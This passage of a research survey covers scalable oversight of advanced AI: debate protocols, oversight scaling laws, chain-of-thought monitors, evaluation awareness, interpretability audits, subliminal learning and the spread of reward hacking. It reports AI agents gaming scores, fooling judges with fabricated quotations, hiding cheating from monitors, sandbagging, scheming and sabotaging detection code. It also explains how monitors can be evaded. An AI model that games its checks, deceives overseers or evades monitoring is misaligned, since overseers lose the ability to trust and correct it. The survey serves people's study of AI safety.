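Bob also has to know which half of Alice's answer is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

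They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to be able to factor RSA-2048 to keep identifying which one as the argument divides the range further. The dishonest debater can say that the honest proof also contains an error somewhere. The judge sees two long arguments in which nearly every step checks out.

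Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge could probably see through this particular trick, but they found less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied. Demanding more certainty does not solve the problem, because honest arguments can also be long. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each, the judge should be only about 37 per cent sure of the conclusion.

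They conclude that debate can establish a claim only if the argument for it is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite several flaws. There may be no such argument for many important decisions. An expert with long experience can have good reason to be 90 per cent confident of something but be unable to break the reasoning into steps that a layperson can check. A superintelligence that had developed its own concepts would have this difficulty with every human judge.

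In response, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and an estimator, Bob, only states how likely each is to be true. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. She loses if she hides a flaw too well to find it herself. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give the two dishonest claims a probability of 50 per cent each, and Alice could not show that he is wrong about one of them because she does not know where the factors are either.

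Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The protocol therefore rejects correct arguments that are unstable. This is safer than accepting wrong ones, though a company might reject a good successor because nobody could find a stable argument for it.

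The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

The paper also describes how debate might work on AI-written software. One AI submits a large change to a program, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. They trace the disagreement to a library, and then to whether its installed version matches its documentation. A person can check that in a minute without understanding the rest of the change. This would ease the review bottleneck at AI companies if the critic can locate the errors.

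### Debates in front of real judges

Early debate experiments gave mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When everyone had the same information, judges often did as well without debate. Supervisors of AI development may well have the same information as the debaters, because they can see all of a successor's code, but be unable to understand it.

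*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges that could see the whole problem. In the control condition, an AI proposed a solution and defended it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the AI could also criticise the solution. The last column gives the change in a score that weighs the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

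| Debater | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

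The capability gap alone does not explain when a critic helps. The gap is about nine points in both the first and fourth rows, yet the critic helped in only one of them. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two rows, where the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

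With a superintelligence, the critic would certainly be better than a human judge. The weak point would be how well the judge checks the criticisms, which depends on time and attention as well as ability. A company could test this beforehand by giving reviewers a mix of true and false criticisms and counting how many they investigate.

Carro and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment with people. They had 507 participants judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing the cases. About half held a mistaken belief about the topic beforehand. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read one debate. It did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which might be wrong. Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

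Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but with only two possible answers, random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. In the off-switch game, even a very uncertain machine gains little by consulting someone who errs 42 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, could easily be due to chance.

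AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though the fall could be due to chance. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. These results matter because companies that want quick reviews will be tempted to use AI judges for most of them.

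Weak judges may do better if the AI systems cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the result. This beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judges, but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones. A shared conclusion is easier to follow than a debate, but two misaligned advisers could also easily use one to mislead a judge, who would have no disagreement to alert them.

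### Training an AI to win debates

Debate was originally a training method, and training is a harder test because the system learns whatever wins debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. They used the correct answers only for measurement.

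Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it was writing comments in the judge's voice about nine times in ten. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Kenton and colleagues then also trained the same model to act as a critic. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the share of correct answers did not collapse. It peaked at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model that trained on the correct answers. Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between those two baselines. The stability matters more than this modest gain, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when the judge had started to fail and so would not know when to stop training.

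However, the critic also learned to fool the judge. It wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate until the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think debate training without such limits would usually produce a critic that fools the judge. A short limit keeps the debate fair but may leave no room to explain a subtle fault.

The critic's behaviour also casts doubt on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but because it was rewarded for winning, it learned to nitpick them instead. When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first AI reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. When the researchers instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it learned only slowly. In all these tests, the judge came from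 the same family of models and the problems had definite answers. People supervising a superintelligence would have neither advantage.

### Success rates at a measured gap

The experiments so far show whether a method helps at one capability gap. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how success changes as the gap grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

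A model's general ability differs from its skill at a particular game, so the study paired many models as overseer and opponent in four games and estimated how skill at each game depended on general ability. The table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
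| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious feature in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate looks far better than the others, but a judge who picked sides at random would succeed half the time, so at this gap the judge had learned almost nothing from the debate. The changes in scores with ability were more encouraging. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, more capable models did better at planting backdoors because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

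These figures already assume the best available number of steps in a chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. A company might do this with successive generations of its models. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the chance that oversight succeeds at every step, and an example shows when a chain helps.

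Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, each game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally capable, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. With a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind and succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, every overseer has a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76 per cent of the time. The chance that all four succeed is 0.76⁴, or about 33 per cent, which is the highest for any number of steps.

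Without the built-in advantage, a single step succeeds about 1 per cent of the time and two steps 0.8 per cent, so the chain slightly lowers the chance of success. Oversight chains work best when the task favours the overseer, for example because hiding a fault takes more skill than finding it. In the most favourable cases that Engels and colleagues modelled, a chain raised the chance of success from about 5 to about 95 per cent.

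The model treats every system that passes its check as trustworthy, and the result of each check as independent of the others. A system that passed by deceiving its overseer would become an overseer itself. A separate difficulty is Gumbau Mezquita's result that a tower of self-modifying supervisors cannot certify itself. The games are also artificial. The researchers told models to misbehave, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and an AI that describes an escape might be unable to carry one out. The percentages are therefore poor predictions for a real superintelligence, but they show how quickly an overseer can fall behind.

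### Criticising the criticism

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests whether a judge who cannot assess an answer can still assess a criticism of it, or a criticism of that criticism. The idea extends the familiar claim that checking work is easier than doing it, since writing a criticism is also work that can be checked.

Suppose an AI writes a long proof. One critic says step 40 assumes what it is supposed to prove. A second critic says the first misread the step, because the assumption comes from an earlier result. The judge only has to look up that result. The study tested such chains of criticism with people criticising people, with people judging AI answers and criticisms, and with AI systems alone. It found encouraging evidence that each level was easier to judge than the one below. The experiments with human judges included tasks on which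 AI outperforms the average person.

It is less clear whether longer chains are worth the effort. Elasky and colleagues got most of the benefit of debate from a single criticism, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply helped a weakened judge but not their standard one. A chain also narrows the judge's attention. A judge who correctly settles a dispute about step 40 still does not know whether step 70 contains an error that no critic mentioned. If the same model writes the answer and all the criticisms, it may miss the same errors at every level or deliberately not mention them.

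### AI agents as oversight researchers

By 2026, AI systems could do some of the research on overseeing stronger AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak teacher and strong student were both small open models. Each copy proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared its findings on a forum and sent predictions to a separate computer, which returned a score.

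Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap. In five further days, the agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of working time between them at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had far more time, since two people working ordinary days would have put in little more than 100 hours. But a company can buy agent hours at $22 each and run hundreds of agents at once.

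The agents still depended on people to choose a problem with a single objective score, build the scoring system, and give each agent a different starting point. Without different starting points, the agents converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

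The agents were looking for a way to train a model without an answer key, but after every attempt they could see whether they were getting closer from a score based on the correct answers. Supervisors of a superintelligence would have to trust a finished method without that guidance, so the important question is whether the methods work in new settings.

The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding. Another recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made coding worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it was one that had recovered 78 per cent, so the method that recovered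 97 per cent may never have been tested in production.

The agents also cheated in ways that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. On mathematics problems, one ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer, which was usually right. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Limiting how often agents could submit stopped this only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers found and disqualified these cases, but new ones appeared when they patched the system.

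People could still follow the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than people would have needed to invent them. This supports Christiano's argument that checking research is easier than doing it, at least at the present capability gap. Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward only the final score, agents will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify.

A follow-up experiment came closer to the way a company might build a successor. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten measurable faults in small models, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents reduced all ten, and the improvements held on a test the agents had never seen. Their ideas also outperformed those of 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't revise their ideas after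 seeing results.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten faults. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 per cent of the gap in the released Opus 4.8. A weaker AI can therefore do much of this training when an audit measures its progress. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the audit cannot detect a fault that nobody thought to measure.

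The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, though a few tried to disguise forbidden training data. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection, so a more determined system might be caught less often.

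### What a machine can check

A proof checker gives a more dependable score. In a language such as Lean, an author writes a proof precisely enough for a program to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The checker applies the same rules whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the proof, and it is unaffected by the confident language that sways human and AI judges.

Suppose an AI system writes several hundred mathematics papers in a day, and a few contain a sign error. Only some of the papers come with proofs that a program such as Lean can check. Lean rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, so a complete formal proof rules out such errors. Mathematicians have to find them in the other papers themselves, and hundreds of papers a day are more than they can read carefully.

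People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, because a proof checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. They may also learn that a result is true without understanding why, which is often enough for a supervisor deciding whether to rely on it. A very capable system might look for a bug in the checker instead of a valid proof, which is a good reason to keep the checker small and to run a second one written by different people.

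Some parts of AI development would suit mechanical checks better than others.

| Part of development | What a program could check | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | Whether it gives the same results in less time | Whether the trial runs cover the cases that matter |
| Software that limits network access | Whether it meets a formal specification | Whether the specification covers every way out |
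| A theorem about a training method | Whether the proof is valid | Whether its assumptions fit the real system |
| A finished successor | Whether it reaches the pass mark on each test | Whether the tests show what it will pursue |
| The next research goal | Whether it fits the computing budget | Whether anyone should pursue it |

A pass means different things in different rows of the table, because a proof covers every case its statement describes, while a test covers only the cases somebody ran. The agents that worked out hidden answers from their scores could do so because a high test score doesn't require a good method. If a company treats both results as "verified", reviewers may trust the tests too much.

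Even so, if programs dealt with most questions of speed and correctness, reviewers could save a great deal of time and concentrate on the last column. But if safety is harder to measure than capability, as Chan and colleagues suspect, a company that automated every check it could would probably speed up building successors more than judging them.

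## Experiments on whether a model's faults show and whether successors inherit them

A program can check that a successor is fast, but people also need to know whether the AI that built it had a fault, such as a habit of cheating on tests or a goal its developers never intended, and passed it on. They would have to notice the fault before the successor began work on the next model. If they missed it, much of the outcome would depend on whether such faults persist or die out. Researchers have used present models to study whether people can detect faults and whether faults persist, often by giving a model a fault on purpose so that they know what there is to find.

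### Reading a model's reasoning

The most direct evidence of a fault may be in the model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated monitor that reads this reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The company can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate it. Models that cheat or manipulate data often write that they intend to, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

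On hard tasks, a model may have to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading models use a design called a transformer, in which information passes through a fixed series of layers. Information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the words the model has written. A person can add 7 and 5 in their head but needs paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers, and a transformer uses its chain of thought in the same way. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most dangerous actions, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would take enough reasoning that the model would need to write it down. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, which further training could change.

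The reasoning is informative partly because developers usually reward a model only for its final answer, so the model gains nothing by making the reasoning look good. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, added a monitor's verdict to the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. A company that finds a worrying chain of thought will be tempted to train it away, which may remove the warning without fixing the fault.

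Korbak and colleagues also warn that more reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable English, and that researchers are exploring designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words. An AI looking for a faster successor might well propose such a design. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting one, which they can do only if people still decide which designs to adopt.

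Measurements on current models are fairly encouraging. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor does better when it reads a model's reasoning than when it sees only the model's actions. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time had not made them much harder to monitor. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A company could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, keeping the same ability and improving monitoring at a higher running cost.

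METR's *Progress Report* (2026) outlines a January 2026 study in which agents worked on a hidden task alongside their assigned one while another model watched for it. How often the monitor caught them depended on how strong it was compared with the agent. METR's *Notes* lists earlier experiments in which harder hidden tasks were easier to detect, but small models could learn to evade larger monitors. A human or AI monitor would be much weaker than a superintelligence, and even a stronger monitor might not be enough.

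To hide a plan, a model would have to control what it writes while it reasons, and current models are bad at this. METR measured how often four models followed instructions about their own chain of thought. The average was 2.9 per cent, but a small amount of training raised it to 8.8 per cent on tasks unlike those in the training.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that made models easier to monitor, including models whose reasoning had become less informative. It is unclear how well this improvement survives further training, which every successor would go through. Monitoring can fail because the written reasoning omits relevant information, because nobody can understand it, or because the monitor misreads it. Omission is the most serious problem, since a better monitor cannot recover what the model never wrote, and recent models have become better at solving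 problems without written reasoning.

A monitor's usefulness depends on how the company responds to its alarms as well as on its accuracy. Suppose AI agents produce a million transcripts a day, of which 100 contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 95 of these but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, and fewer than one in a hundred will be genuine. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor can still help if the company responds to an alarm by having the model try again, which takes little effort. It helps much less if a person has to investigate each alarm.

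The record of a model's reasoning also has to be genuine, as does the evidence that AI debaters quote. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that AI systems that hacked other companies in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs. Current systems still seem fairly bad at concealment. Rein wants companies to protect the software that records and displays this evidence as they would any critical security system. AI agents may also maintain that software at a company where they write most of the code.

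### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about deployment and safeguards to risk thresholds, and use test results to judge whether a model has crossed one, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS. A model's awareness that it is being tested makes those results harder to interpret. In a study from November 2026, METR researchers had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

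Models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The Decoder reported a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research edited a model's chain of thought to remove or add awareness that it was being tested. Removing this awareness increased covert misbehaviour and adding it reduced misbehaviour, so some of the good conduct that testers had seen was a reaction to the test.

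In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for the origin of this awareness in a stage of training that aimed only to make the company's o3 model more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tests. Working out how a task is graded generally helps a model earn reward, so training may encourage it unintentionally. If that is right, successors that go through more of this training will probably think about their graders more.

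Later safety training had mixed effects. In one scenario, which tested whether the model would falsify records, reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have become honest, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet rule out that it had only stopped writing such thoughts down. In another scenario, where the model learned that a high score would stop its deployment, deliberate underperformance and other misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent of samples between the end of capability training and release.

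A blogger's quick experiment suggests that a newer model changes its behaviour more than its predecessor when told that a task is part of a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, and sometimes added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. Testers who saw only the 7 per cent figure would underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats without the line by a factor of nearly five. peralice calls the findings very tentative.

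The same experiment shows how a model's good record can mislead a human reviewer. Fable 5.2 had cheated so little across a wider set of traps that peralice at first suspected the automated grader of raising false alarms. On closer inspection, the grader was right, and the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental flaw.

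Test awareness does not always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured raised its score if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong.

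These results may fit with peralice's, because the line that reduced cheating also revealed what the benchmark measured. A model's guess about the purpose of a test seems to matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. Supervisors could allow for a constant bias, such as every model behaving 10 per cent better under test, but they cannot make a fixed allowance for an error that changes direction with the model's guess.

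Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. For *AutoHoney*, Google DeepMind researchers gave models a goal that conflicted with their task and planted opportunities for sabotage in four real codebases. Even an arbitrary goal, such as promoting mechanical pencils, led to substantial scheming. Models usually schemed less when they recognised the test, though some schemed anyway. This partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a fake opportunity to fool only a foolish AI. Some models act badly even when they aren't fooled, but a capable AI with a goal of its own would have more reason to be careful. METR is unsure whether sufficiently realistic simulations are feasible even for current systems.

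### Looking inside the model

If a model's words and test results are both unreliable, people can try to read its internal computations, which is the aim of interpretability research. As a model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look in these numbers for a pattern that appears when, for example, the model treats its situation as a test. They can then suppress the pattern and see what changes.

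In a safety audit that a commenter quotes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, an online discussion, Anthropic suppressed an internal pattern linked to a model's awareness of being tested. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved moderately more, which was more than Claude Opus 4.5 normally did but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other patterns, including random ones, had much smaller effects. This is better evidence than anything the model could write about itself, because the researchers changed its internal state and then saw its behaviour change. The result confirms that test awareness had hidden some misbehaviour, but more could still be hidden because researchers can only suppress patterns they have found.

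Later audits examined the model's internals more routinely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored what the tools revealed. On a plain reading, the model internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

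Interpretability has also helped people find a fault without knowing in advance what it was. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. The training data also helped, so the three teams' success was not due to interpretability alone. The teams were also looking for a single, deliberately planted fault, whereas a real successor might have several or none.

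People would have to repeat this work within each development cycle, because a new model may represent the same idea with a different pattern. They might not know what to look for in a superintelligence that uses concepts people lack. OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring, and audits that try to make a model fail, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where each method falls short.

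### Measuring what a successor can do

How much supervision a successor needs depends on how capable it is. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

One reason is that these abilities include judgement, which a program cannot score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Meeting that bar evidently doesn't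 mean that METR finds the designs useful, but progress on this task would matter a great deal to supervisors, who need new tests for each new model.

Tests also become too easy. By early 2026, models could do nearly all of METR's expanded set of tasks, and making harder ones takes a lot of human time. If each task takes a skilled person a month, and three people have to complete it to establish how long it takes, a set of 50 tasks would need more than 12 person-years of work. A company whose models improved every few weeks would have to spread that work across many people or accept rougher estimates.

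In METR's trials of how much AI speeds up programmers, some programmers declined to take part, or held back work that they expected AI to speed up, because the trial might have made them do it without AI. The measured speedup was therefore probably too low. As people rely more on AI, fewer of them are available to work without it for comparison.

Even a clear score may mislead. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The time horizon has similar problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people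 take to complete tasks. This changed the rate at which horizons double by less than 10 per cent, but an error as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A supervisor can therefore trust the trend more than any single horizon estimate, but a threshold for stricter supervision depends on such an estimate.

A model can distort the results of its own tests. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research test and obtained the answers, which made it look better at research than it was. A model could also underperform to hide its ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that some models could do this when told to, but found no evidence of them doing it unprompted. Underestimating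 a model's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it could lead a company to supervise a successor too little.

### Traits that pass through training data

A model that builds its successor will probably write some of the successor's training data. People could read that data to look for signs of a fault, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that some traits leave none. They call the effect subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment:

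1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. The researchers train a "student" model on these sequences, which never mention cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes names cats.

Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations from the data and found that harmful tendencies could still pass in the same way. A reviewer could read every line of such data and approve it.

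The student picks up the teacher's other behaviour only if the two share a base, meaning that both started from the same trained model or a very similar one. Almost all of their internal numbers then match, so an adjustment that makes the student's sequences more like the teacher's also tends to move the rest of its behaviour toward the teacher's.

Whether this threatens a chain of successors depends on how the company builds them. If it makes each new version by further training the same base on data from the previous version, each one meets the condition. If it trains a new base from scratch, hidden signals of this kind should not carry over, although a fault that is visible in the data still could. Changing the base occasionally might therefore be a useful precaution.

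The effect may also be narrower than it first seemed. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original model unchanged and adjusting a small set of added numbers. If that is right, the risk is lower for a company that retrains the whole model. OpenAI's models showed the effect reliably, but it is hard to tell whether LoRA explains it there, because OpenAI does not disclose how it trains the models that customers adapt. The paper concentrates on open models for that reason.

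### Faults that survive or spread in training

Safety training may suppress a fault without removing it. In their experiments, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a future model, a hypothetical "GPT-5". The Decoder reports that alignment training suppressed the goal, but carefully chosen prompts brought the behaviour back. When the researchers trained another safety-trained model further for performance alone, its alignment eroded. A developer that keeps improving a model after its last safety check could therefore weaken the alignment it checked.

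One fault can also lead to others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. Around the time it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the code in 12 per cent of cases. An AI with this fault would be a bad choice to build a successor's safety tests.

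Ordinary safety training did not fully remove the problem. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled the training but remained misaligned in some longer tasks, where an AI that does research would do most of its work. Three measures helped more: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last measure reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated almost every time. Without that permission, the model seems to have learned from its cheating that it was the kind of system that breaks rules.

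Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3 during its capability training and found no such spread. But o3 had rarely succeeded in cheating during that stage, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that developers should work hard to close loopholes before a model finds them. In a self-improving system, AI would probably write many of the training tasks, and people would have to check them for loopholes as fast as the AI wrote them.

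### Cheating that passes between agents

A fault can also pass from one AI to another without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, though four-fifths of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. Every agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told the agent to stop and report any task it could not complete.

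In Vaid's experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' work, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before the record held anything to copy, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence, which said that passing code would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone with that sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated when they worked in teams without it.

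The table shows what happened once agents could see a cheat, or had seen one earlier.

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% | 7% when working alone |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
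| Only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | 32% after an empty record |
| A cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | 2% with no cheating neighbour |

In the networks, each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, and nothing was labelled as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating did not always carry over from one problem to another.

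Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission as well as a method. They often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning, and internal measurements of one small open model gave similar but less clear evidence. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. So if a human reviewer finds a bad change a day late and corrects the record, other agents may still repeat it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

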